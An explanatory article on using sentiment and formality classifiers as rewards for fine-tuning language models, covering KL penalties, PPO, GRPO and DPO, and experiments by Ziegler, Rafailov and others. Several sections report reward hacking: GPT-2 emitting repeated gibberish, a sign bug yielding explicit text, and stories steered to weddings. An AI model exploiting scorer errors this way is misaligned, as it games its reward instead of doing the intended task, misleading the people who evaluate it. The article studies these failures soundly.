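# Sentiment, formality, irony, emotion and toxicity classifiers as rewards for fine-tuning language models

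## How a text classifier becomes a training reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and draws one of them. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then often fine-tune it, which means training it further towards a narrower goal. One way to express that goal in numbers is to use a text classifier, a second and usually smaller model that takes a passage and returns a score for each of a few classes, such as positive and negative, or toxic and harmless. A classifier that scores texts for one such property is called an attribute classifier. When developers use its score to steer fine-tuning, the score becomes the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from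 rewards, the language model being trained is called the policy.

Much of a classifier's appeal as a reward is its low cost. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about two million sampled texts per run. Few teams could pay people to rate that many, but a classifier can score them for little more than the price of computing time.

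### One training step

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library of fine-tuning code, contains a small example in which GPT-2 learns to write favourable film reviews. Each training step begins with a prompt taken from the opening words of an IMDb review. If the prompt is "The film starts slowly, and", the policy, GPT-2, might continue with "grows into a delight". The program then passes the whole sentence to a sentiment classifier.

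The classifier returns one logit per class. A logit is a raw score with no upper or lower limit, and a higher logit means stronger evidence for the class. Let the logits be −1.5 for negative and 2.5 for positive. The softmax function converts them into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

softmax score of class k = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

The positive class gets a probability of e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^−1.5), which is 0.982. With two classes, only the gap between the logits affects the probabilities, so logits of 0 and 4 would give the same result.

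Any of these numbers can serve as the reward, but they behave differently once the classifier is confident. A second, more enthusiastic continuation with logits of −3.5 and 4.5 has a softmax score of 0.9997, barely above the first one's 0.982, but its positive logit is higher by 2. A softmax reward therefore flattens out, while a logit reward keeps rising. Hugging Face's example uses the positive logit. Ziegler and colleagues used the log odds of the positive class, which in a two-class classifier is the positive logit minus the negative one. That gives 4 for the first continuation and 8 for the second.

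The program then updates the policy. Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so the program cannot use calculus to trace how a small change in the policy's parameters would have changed the classifier's score. It uses reinforcement learning instead, which works by trial and error. The program subtracts the reward it would expect for that prompt from the actual reward, and the difference is called the advantage. The update makes the continuation's tokens more probable in their context if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. In the simplest version, the same advantage applies to every token, including "into" and "a" as well as "delight". The classifier's own parameters stay fixed. Since the program needs only a score from the classifier, developers can even use one that they reach only through an online service.

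### The KL penalty and the optimal policy

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy that maximises only expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. With a sentiment classifier as the reward, it might write the same rave review every time. They call this distribution collapse. Even a flawless reward would not prevent it, because the objective gives no credit for variety.

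The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. The program keeps a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, the reference model, and deducts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away from it. Ziegler and colleagues write the penalised reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the continuation, and r the reward from the classifier. π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities of the continuation under the policy and under the reference model, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. If fine-tuning has made a continuation ten times as probable as it used to be, the deduction is β log 10, or about 2.3β. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

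Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy close to text on which the reward is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task. A sentiment score doesn't measure grammar or topic, so the reference model has to supply both. Without the penalty, their GPT-2 runs ended in strings of repeated words.

The penalised objective has an exact solution. The policy with the highest average R is

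π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any policy π, the average of R equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_opt. Only the second part depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule: the reference model is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the evidence that updates it.

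Suppose that a prompt has just three possible continuations.

| Continuation | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "never recovers" | 0.70 | −2 | 3% | 40% |
| B: "picks up later on" | 0.25 | 1 | 19% | 39% |
| C: "is a wonderful, wonderful joy" | 0.05 | 4 | 78% | 21% |

For β = 1, the weights are 0.70 × e^−2 = 0.095, 0.25 × e^1 = 0.680 and 0.05 × e^4 = 2.730. Dividing each by their sum, 3.504, gives the percentages. For β = 3, the exponents shrink to −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, so the result stays much closer to the reference model. The average reward rises from −0.95 under the reference model to 0.43 with β = 3 and 3.26 with β = 1. Without any penalty, C would get 100% of the probability. At the β = 1 optimum, the penalised reward R is 1.25 for each of A, B and C, so shifting probability among them cannot raise the average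 penalised reward.

Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β that suits one classifier may therefore be far too weak for another whose logits vary more, or far too strong for one whose logits vary less.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the method that Ziegler and colleagues used. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had introduced it for simulated robots and video games. In language-model training the program samples a batch of continuations, subtracts the KL penalty token by token, and adds the classifier's score at the last token. A second network, the value model, learns to predict the reward still to come at each point in the text, and the advantage A is roughly the amount by which the outcome beats that prediction. PPO then makes several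 passes over the same batch. For each token it takes the ratio of the current probability to the probability at the time of sampling, and it maximises the average of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this setting averaged 0.82, against −0.39 without clipping or any penalty. Clipping removes the incentive for a larger change but does not cap the change itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. It also measures from the start of the current batch, so many small steps can still carry the policy a long way from the reference model. Holding it near that model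 is the job of the KL penalty.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model, which saves memory because that model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for training on mathematics problems. The program samples a group of continuations for the same prompt. Each continuation's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and applies to all its tokens. Four continuations with rewards of −1, 1, 1 and 3 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The clipped objective is the same as in PPO, but the KL term is added directly to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) instead of to the reward. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that groups tend to be large because each continuation's advantage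 is measured only against the rest of its group. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of texts and involves no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the optimal-policy formula and solved it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two continuations of the same prompt. For a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, training minimises

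−log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x)/ρ(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/ρ(y⁻|x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). People usually supply the preferences, but a classifier can do it too. In a film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 write four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier, meaning an existing one that they used unchanged, scored them all, and the higher-scoring member of every possible pair counted as preferred. That makes six pairs per prompt and 150,000 in total.

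The same classifier score has a different effect under each method. PPO responds to its size. GRPO rescales it within the group, so softmax scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 produce the same advantages as in the example above. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise, then counts as much as the difference between a hostile review and a warm one. Users of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* can turn off the division by the standard deviation, but the size of each update then depends on the raw scale of the reward. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so it treats a pair scored 0.99 and 0.98 the same as a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01.

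Hugging Face's GRPO software omits the KL penalty by default (β = 0) because several studies of reasoning models found it inessential. In that kind of training, a program can often check whether the answer is right. A classifier's score offers no such check, so anyone who uses one as a reward should probably reconsider the default.

DPO scored higher than PPO at every KL divergence in the film-review experiment, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. But the classifier that labelled the pairs also graded the results, so the comparison only measures how well each method raised that classifier's score. Readers might have ranked the reviews differently.

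### What a classifier's test results measure

Developers evaluate a classifier on test texts that they kept out of its training. Suppose a toxicity classifier receives 1,000 test comments, 100 of which human annotators have labelled toxic. A confusion matrix sets the labels against the predictions:

| | Predicted toxic | Predicted harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 60 | 40 |
| Labelled harmless | 30 | 870 |

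Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 930 out of 1,000, or 93%. Precision for the toxic class is the share of toxic predictions that are correct, 60 out of 90, or 67%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches, 60 out of 100, or 60%. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.63 for the toxic class and 0.96 for the harmless class. Macro F1 is the plain average over classes, 0.80, and it counts the rare class as heavily as the common one. It is preferable to accuracy because a useless classifier that labels everything harmless would have an accuracy of 90% but a macro F1 of only 0.47.

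These measures depend only on which class scores highest, while calibration concerns the classifier's confidence in its prediction. If a classifier gives 200 comments a toxicity score of about 0.9, about 180 of them should be toxic. If only 120 are, the classifier is overconfident.

Two classifiers with the same macro F1 can behave quite differently as rewards, because F1 does not measure calibration. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten leaves every predicted label, and therefore F1, unchanged, but pushes the softmax scores towards 0 and 1. If the reward is the logit, this is equivalent to dividing the KL penalty coefficient β by ten.

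### Attribute classifiers and preference reward models

Much of the literature on fine-tuning with rewards concerns a different kind of scorer, the preference reward model. It is trained on comparisons in which an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a 2026 course, describes how developers add a final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single score, r, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of choice in which the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Ziegler and colleagues used a variant in which people chose the best of four continuations.

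An attribute classifier learns from labels on single texts, such as a review marked positive or a comment marked toxic. Its log odds are zero when both classes are equally likely. A preference model's scores have no such fixed zero, because adding a constant to all of them leaves its predictions unchanged. A preference score also combines whatever the annotators cared about, perhaps accuracy, tone and length. An attribute score covers only one property, which makes it easier to interpret but leaves everything else about the text unrewarded.

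The preference model also tends to have more suitable training texts. It usually learns from comparisons between outputs of a language model, often the one that developers are about to fine-tune. An attribute classifier learns mostly from labelled texts that people wrote, such as product reviews or forum comments, so its training data tends to be less like the text it will have to score.

### Scores on text that training has selected

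The central difficulty with classifier rewards is that a classifier's test accuracy does not show how often it will be wrong during fine-tuning. Test accuracy is measured on texts that people wrote, usually for reasons unrelated to the classifier, while the policy produces texts because similar ones scored well before. A sentiment classifier that labels 95% of held-out reviews correctly would make a tolerable number of mistakes as a filter for ordinary reviews. When it is used as a reward, however, fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of whatever scores highest, whether or not the score is correct, so the proportion of errors among the policy's outputs can climb well above 5%.

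In the earlier table, the probability of continuation C rose from 5% to 78% because its reward was 4. Training has worked if that 4 reflects real enthusiasm, but if the classifier merely adds something for each "wonderful", the policy has learned to repeat an adjective, and the measured reward has risen just as much. Because the optimal-policy formula is exponential in the reward, even a moderate overestimate can make a continuation much more likely than it should be.

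Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is computed, without producing what its designers wanted. The term does not imply that the policy intends to do this. Reward hacking differs from distribution collapse, which can occur even when the reward contains no errors. Lambert also distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that exploits its reward improves its score as much on new prompts as on old ones, and the fault is in the reward. Lambert's examples include models that repeat rare tokens because some quirk in the reward model's training gave those tokens high scores.

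The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to text that the reference model would plausibly have written, but it holds back deserved high scores as well as mistaken ones. Ziegler and colleagues describe another remedy for preference reward models, in which developers collect fresh human judgements on the policy's current outputs and retrain the scorer during fine-tuning. Developers could do the same for an attribute classifier, but they would give up part of the saving that made it attractive. In any case, they need a person or a classifier that played no part in the reward to evaluate the trained policy, because the reward curve will rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

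## A review-sentiment classifier as the reward for GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to fine-tune GPT-2 on human judgements, and they first tested the method with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Human judgements have to be collected one at a time, but the classifier could score any text, so they could check how close training came to the best possible result. In a later comparison, readers clearly preferred a model trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier.

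### The rehearsal

The classifier was a small Transformer, the same type of neural network as GPT-2, with 6 layers, 8 attention heads and an embedding size of 512. It was trained on a sample of Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative, and its log odds of "positive" served as the reward. The policy in these first experiments was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues had already trained it further on BookCorpus, a large collection of novels, so that it would write fiction. Each prompt was a BookCorpus excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens. The policy added 24 tokens, and the classifier scored the whole passage, although it had been trained on product reviews rather than fiction.

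Runs with the same KL coefficient β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, depending on the random seed, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the program therefore aimed at a fixed KL divergence and adjusted β as it went:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 20% or more above the target, β grows by 2% per update, and if it is 20% or more below, β shrinks by 2%. In one set of runs the target was 8 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Over 24 tokens, that averages a third of a nat per token, so the policy typically gave a token it wrote about 1.4 times the probability the reference model would have given it.

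Policies that moved further from the reference model earned more reward and wrote less natural text. To judge how much reward PPO achieved for a given KL divergence, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, PPO was still well short of the optimum at the same divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. This check only works for modest divergences, because the reference model rarely produces the texts that a distant policy tends to write. At 8 nats, it is typically about 3,000 times less likely than the policy to produce them, and at 15 nats about three million times less likely. Reward kept rising at divergences too large to check this way.

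The simulated experiment was mainly meant to show how many human judgements the method would need. For each query, the program recorded whichever of four continuations had the highest classifier score as the "human" choice. A reward model trained on these choices then replaced the classifier as the reward. Between 20,000 and 60,000 queries were enough for the policy to reach nearly the same classifier score as when PPO used the classifier directly on all two million samples. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the learned reward model.

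### Against human labels

For the real task, workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI read an excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. Their instructions were to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood that events implied, and to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative. The policy was now a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and the KL target was 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues then compared models on 1,024 test excerpts, with three labellers voting on each. The table shows how often the majority preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices.

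| Compared with | Majority preferred the 5,000-choice model |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before reinforcement learning | 88% |
| Model trained on the review classifier | 77% |
| Model trained on 20,000 human choices | 48% |
| Model trained on 5,000 choices, some collected during training | 50% |

(The paper's introduction gives 86% for the first row.) Quadrupling the number of labels made no real difference, so 5,000 were enough for this task. That is far fewer than the 20,000 or more that the simulated labeller needed, though the two figures come from models of different sizes and different measures of success.

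The table doesn't directly compare the classifier-trained model with the original GPT-2, but one can estimate the result. The first two rows correspond to odds of 7.3 to 1 and 3.3 to 1. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, dividing the first by the second gives odds of 2.2 to 1, so labellers would have preferred the classifier-trained model to the original about 69% of the time. This estimate is crude because it relies on majority votes. The review classifier probably did make the stories happier, but much less than human labels did.

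The classifier may well have done worse because it was trained on reviews and then applied to fiction. The published samples, which include three continuations per model for each of three excerpts, support this explanation. Several continuations from the classifier-trained model read like customer reviews. After a character's remarks about a local politician, one includes "I love that story. You should read it again." In another, someone announces "I love this whole room" during what seems to be a tense scene between two characters.

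The labels also measured different things. Reviewers rate the work itself and can give full marks to a harrowing thriller, whereas the labellers judged moods and events inside the story. In one continuation from the classifier-trained model, a boy reports that a friend "was kidnapped by these guys", which is bad for the characters but doesn't suggest a bad review. The model trained on human choices also had a formula, but a more suitable one. Seven of its nine published continuations mention a smile, compared with two from the classifier-trained model and none from the original GPT-2.

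The classifier's size may also have mattered. Its six layers hold roughly 19 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, while the reward model for human choices started from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. A larger classifier trained on the same reviews might have worked better on novels. Ziegler and colleagues also do not state how far the classifier-trained policy had moved from the reference model in this comparison. If that distance was much more or less than 10 nats, part of the gap reflects a different balance between happiness and fluency.

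The choice of judges also favoured the human-trained model, because they came from the same workforce as the people whose choices had trained its reward model. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", since it shows only that training fitted those people's judgements. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the announcement of the work, says that the labellers' preferences did not always match the company's own, although its example comes from a summarisation task. On sentiment, two labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%, so 77% is a large margin.

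The text domain, the meaning of the labels and the size of the scorer all changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. The samples suggest that the domain and the labels mattered more than the size. A useful follow-up would be to train the same small network on fiction that people had labelled for happiness. If that closed most of the gap, the problem would be the Amazon labels rather than classifiers in general.

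### Gibberish, a sign error and wedding parties

The classifier-trained model wrote English. Ziegler and colleagues also published samples from a run without the KL penalty. That model produced exactly the same string for both continuations of each of three unrelated excerpts. The string starts with an exclamation mark, followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The samples show both distribution collapse and reward hacking. The average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is a positive review.

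They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choice of tokens random, but this alone was not an adequate substitute for the KL penalty. The output became slightly more varied but no more sensible, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly" among stray names and word fragments, and it also scored about +8.0.

A programming error in the same project showed that the penalty does not protect against a wrong reward. A change to the code reversed the sign of the penalised reward, R = r − β log(π/ρ). This would normally produce incoherent text, because the penalty becomes a bonus for moving away from the reference model. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for that term. Training therefore maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), which favours fluent text with the lowest possible score. This run used human labels instead of the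 review classifier. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving labellers a way to stop training, like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line. With a classifier as the reward, there may be nobody to notice a problem and stop training, since it can continue without anyone reading the samples.

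There may be an intermediate stage between readable fiction and gibberish, but the evidence for it is an anecdote. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, recounts a story from Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, that went "something like this". While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a GPT model for too long against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model's continuations ended up describing a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the current story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The team had tried only prompts from fiction and, as far as Christiano knew, did not investigate further. The post does not identify the reward model, so it may not have been the Amazon classifier.

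If the account is accurate, the classifier need not have scored anything wrongly, because wedding parties are happy occasions. A weak sentiment model might classify weddings as positive with more confidence than other good news. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring ending for almost any story, and enough training would make every story end with one. *Mysteries of mode collapse* speculates that the section break may be a form of power-seeking, since it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. A more mundane explanation is that section breaks are common in novels, so the reference model gives them a reasonable probability, and starting a new scene may incur a smaller KL penalty than forcing a wedding into an unsuitable one.

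### Film reviews as a test bed

Later researchers mostly moved the task from novels to film reviews, which removes the mismatch between the classifier's training data and the text it scores. Many of them started from Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*. Its policy is the small GPT-2 after one pass through the IMDb reviews, and its reward comes from DistilBERT, a compact language model already fine-tuned to classify the same reviews. The prompts are 2 to 7 tokens long and the continuations are 4 to 15. Most of the settings come from Ziegler and colleagues, but a run uses about 20,000 continuations instead of their two million and takes about two hours on a single graphics processor.

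On 16 test prompts, the median reward rose from −0.55 to 2.48. The classifier gives "this movie was really good!!" a score of 2.56. The mean rose less, from 0.16 to 1.69, so some continuations must still have scored badly. Both sets of scores come from the classifier that supplied the reward, so they confirm that the software works but are little evidence of what the reviews are like. Hugging Face's *Sentiment Tuning Examples*, from a later version of the manual, still names this DistilBERT classifier.

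Rafailov and colleagues used the film-review task to compare DPO with PPO. They found that the default models wrote low-quality text and gave "somewhat inaccurate" rewards, so they switched to GPT-2 large and *SiEBERT* (Heitmann, Siebert and colleagues, 2020), a downloadable classifier built on RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of DistilBERT. SiEBERT's model card reports 96.0% accuracy on held-out IMDb reviews and an average of 93.2% over 15 sets of reviews, tweets and other texts. Its training data came from the same sets. When its developers left each set out of training in turn, accuracy on the omitted set was about 3 points lower on average, so the classifier works fairly well on text from unfamiliar sources, at least when people wrote it.

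The experiment treats SiEBERT's score as the ground truth against which everything else is measured. As in Ziegler's trial experiment, some PPO runs use only a reward model trained on SiEBERT's choices, while others use SiEBERT's score directly. Rafailov and colleagues recorded the average reward and the KL divergence after every 100 training steps across 22 runs with different settings.

With a known scorer, researchers can count how many labels a method needs or measure how much reward it gains for each nat of KL divergence. They can also detect exploitation of a learned reward model, because the learned score will keep rising after the true score has started to fall.

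Evaluating a model with the same classifier that supplied its reward cannot reveal whether the model has exploited the classifier's mistakes, because the evaluation counts those mistakes as correct. The "These These These" model scored close to perfect on the Amazon classifier, and only a KL measurement or a human reader would have revealed the problem. Rankings of training methods may also be unreliable, since a method that is good at finding high-scoring text is also good at finding text that scores high by mistake. The abstract of the DPO paper states that DPO is better than PPO at controlling sentiment, though the experiment compared only scores from SiEBERT. The team must have used some other standard, perhaps their own reading, to judge the default classifier inaccurate, but they did not use that standard in the reported comparison.

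### A word list as the reward

In *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, Padula and Soemers (2024) ran Hugging Face's film-review task with DistilBERT as the reward and then with VADER, a program that uses no neural network. VADER applies a set of rules to a list of words that people have rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and returns a score between −1 and 1. Padula and Soemers were mainly interested in arithmetic and board games, and used film reviews to check their software. GPT-2 and the 410-million-parameter model Pythia improved steadily under both rewards. Code Llama, with 13 billion parameters, improved under neither, which they tentatively blame on a software incompatibility.

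So a word list can guide training about as smoothly as a neural network, but the experiment doesn't show that the resulting reviews were equally good. The reward curves use different scales, and each shows only the score that the model was trained to raise. Scoring the VADER-trained model's reviews with DistilBERT, and the reverse, would have been an easy independent check. Padula and Soemers also found that removing the KL penalty made the DistilBERT reward rise faster and end higher. They acknowledge that the writing may have got worse but did not measure this, and the gibberish in Ziegler's experiment is a good reason to suspect that it did.

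Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used a simpler reward, again on IMDb openings. They summed the VADER ratings of the words in the text, divided by 5, and limited the result to between −10 and 10, because PPO training had collapsed without the limits. "Great" is rated 3.1 and "bad" −2.5, so "a great film" scores 0.62 and "a great film with a bad ending" scores 0.12. Word order has no effect, so "not a great film" also scores 0.62. Repeating "great" 17 times would reach the maximum.

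The three small models they trained did not go that far. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, their average rewards were between 1.43 and 2.07, equivalent to having two or three words like "great" left over after the negative words are offset.

The study aimed to find out what the models had learned about the reward. Marks and colleagues took sentences from reviews and swapped in positive, neutral and negative words, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". They measured how far each swap moved the model's internal activations from those for the neutral version, and gave the distance a minus sign for negative words. They then trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict this signed distance from the activations. If the fine-tuned model had learned VADER's word list, the probe's predictions should rank words in roughly the same order as VADER does.

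The probe's values barely followed VADER's ranking of words. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.093 for the best model, Pythia-160m, and 0.042 and 0.023 for the other two. A value of 0.093 means that the probe put a random pair of words in VADER's order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The probe got the sign right much more often, for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. One of its errors was "precious", which has a score of 2.7 in VADER and −0.81 from the probe. Errors were smaller for words that the fine-tuned model wrote often, which makes sense because a policy learns only from the rewards of texts it has produced.

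The good results on sign are weaker evidence than they look. The probe's training data already indicated which words were negative, so the probe only had to tell the two groups apart, and it could probably do that using the activations of a language model that hadn't been fine-tuned. The study's baseline was a probe with random weights, but a probe of the original model would have been a more useful control. In a more direct test, Marks and colleagues switched off the internal features that GPT-4 had identified as relevant to the task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, and did not change in GPT-Neo-125m.

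## Formality classifiers as rewards for rewriting sentences

Rewriting a sentence leaves a model much less freedom than the film-review experiments did, where any fluent, positive continuation would do. *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer* (Lai, Toral and Nissim, 2021) pairs the informal sentence "I've watched it and it is AWESOME!!!!" with the formal "I viewed it and I believe it is a quality program." Researchers call this task formality transfer and train models to do it in both directions.

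Most of them use GYAFC (Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus), which Sudha Rao and Joel Tetreault released in 2018. It pairs informal sentences from a question-and-answer site with formal rewrites by annotators. It has about 52,000 training pairs on entertainment and music, and about as many on family and relationships. Each test sentence has four human rewrites for comparison.

A formality classifier scores only the output, so it doesn't measure whether the rewrite keeps the input's meaning. If its score is the only reward, the best policy returns the same very formal sentence for every input. Gong, Bhat and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*, note that an unchanged copy keeps all of the meaning but has none of the new style, while a random sentence from the target style does the opposite. Liu and May (2025), in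 *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, had several systems rewrite song lyrics in the style of Shakespeare, including one that was rewarded only for style during training. For "I'm not sorry that it's over", that system returned the opening of *Richard III*, "Now is the winter of our discontent".

Such complete failures must have been rare on GYAFC, where the same system had an average style score of 0.783, against 0.618 for a similar system without the reward, and their average similarity to the source was almost the same (0.734 and 0.735). A style reward can push a model to drop the source's meaning, but whether this happens also depends on the model's starting point and the rest of the training objective.

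### A TextCNN reward for GPT-2 and BART

Lai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and BART, a model whose original training consisted of restoring corrupted text. Their style reward came from TextCNN, a small convolutional network that they trained to tell formal from informal sentences and then froze:

R_style = λ_style [p(target style | output) − p(source style | output)]

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the bracket equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the target style. It ranges from −1 to 1 and, like any reward based on softmax scores, levels off once the classifier is confident, so exaggerating the style adds little reward. GPT-2 also models the source sentence, so it received a matching reward for keeping that sentence in the original style.

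The reward for content uses BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with a human rewrite:

R_BLEU = λ_BLEU [BLEU(greedy output) − BLEU(sampled output)]

The baseline for the sampled output is the greedy output, which takes the most probable token at each step. After trying several weights, Lai and colleagues set λ_style to 1 and λ_BLEU to 0.2. Training also keeps the ordinary supervised loss, which makes the human rewrites more probable. Without a KL penalty, training relies on this loss to keep the model close to sensible text.

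The BLEU formula printed in Lai's paper has the wrong sign. If the sample matches the human rewrite better than the greedy output does, R_BLEU is negative, and the update makes the better sentence less probable. The formula comes from *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer* (Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same difference as a factor in a loss, where the sign is right. The error may be in Lai's paper but not in the code.

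The table shows BLEU and style accuracy on the GYAFC test sets, for both directions together. Style accuracy is the share of outputs that a TextCNN assigns to the target style.

| Model and subject | No reward | Style reward | BLEU reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, entertainment | 0.549, 82.1% | 0.543, 91.7% | 0.546, 82.2% | 0.542, 92.3% |
| BART base, entertainment | 0.578, 78.4% | 0.571, 84.1% | 0.576, 77.7% | 0.577, 85.9% |
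| GPT-2, relationships | 0.576, 85.0% | 0.569, 91.6% | 0.577, 86.0% | 0.572, 91.5% |
| BART base, relationships | 0.600, 80.1% | 0.601, 87.4% | 0.602, 79.8% | 0.595, 88.2% |

The style reward raised style accuracy by 6 to 10 points and lowered BLEU by at most 0.007. The BLEU reward had almost no effect, alone or combined with the style reward. Lai and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models already preserve most of the content. With a tenth of the entertainment pairs, BART reached a BLEU of 0.547, while a recurrent network trained from scratch on all of them reached 0.403. As the recurrent network's training data grew from a tenth to the full set, its BLEU rose from 0.231 to 0.403 but its style accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.4%, probably because it is easier to write formally without having to preserve the source's content.

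The best model, BART large with both rewards and training data from both subjects, had harmonic means of BLEU and accuracy of 0.719 and 0.728. The best earlier system in the same setting had 0.661 and 0.677. BART base, trained on the same data without any reward, reached 0.669 and 0.689. Adding both rewards raised its scores to 0.702 and 0.721, so the rewards account for a little over half of the improvement over the earlier system.

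### What satisfies a formality classifier

Lai and colleagues also give scores for individual sentences. One informal source begins "i say omarion.he has the hair clothes and body,a triple deal". GPT-2, trained with both rewards, corrected the capitals and the spacing after punctuation without changing any words, and its version got a formality score of 1.000. The recurrent network left out the triple deal and also got 1.000. An earlier system ran two words together as "omarionhe" and still got 0.892.

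In the other direction, the source sentence is "I suggest avoiding hot dogs, and not watching this movie with your little sister." The last column of the table scores four systems' outputs using Lai's weights, with 2p − 1 for style plus 0.2 × BLEU. This score uses the intended sign for BLEU and omits the greedy baseline, which is the same for every sample.

| Output | Informality score p | BLEU | Combined reward |
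|---|---|---|---|
| Source copied unchanged | 0.004 | 0.417 | −0.91 |
| "Avoid hot dogs and don't watch this movie with your little sister." | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.81 |
| "avoid hot dogs and not watch this movie with your little sister." | 0.925 | 0.610 | 0.97 |
| "don't watch this movie with your little sister." | 1.000 | 0.599 | 1.12 |

The sentence without the hot dogs earns the highest reward. The first complete rewrite would overtake it only if BLEU's weight were raised from 0.2 to more than 1.7. These BLEU scores use four human rewrites, while the training formula uses one, so the exact figures would differ in training. The scores suggest that a contraction or a lower-case first letter is enough for a sentence to count as informal, and that having both is better still. A few sentences from different models cannot prove this. A proper test would change only the capitals, or only the contractions,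 in many sentences and record how the score changes.

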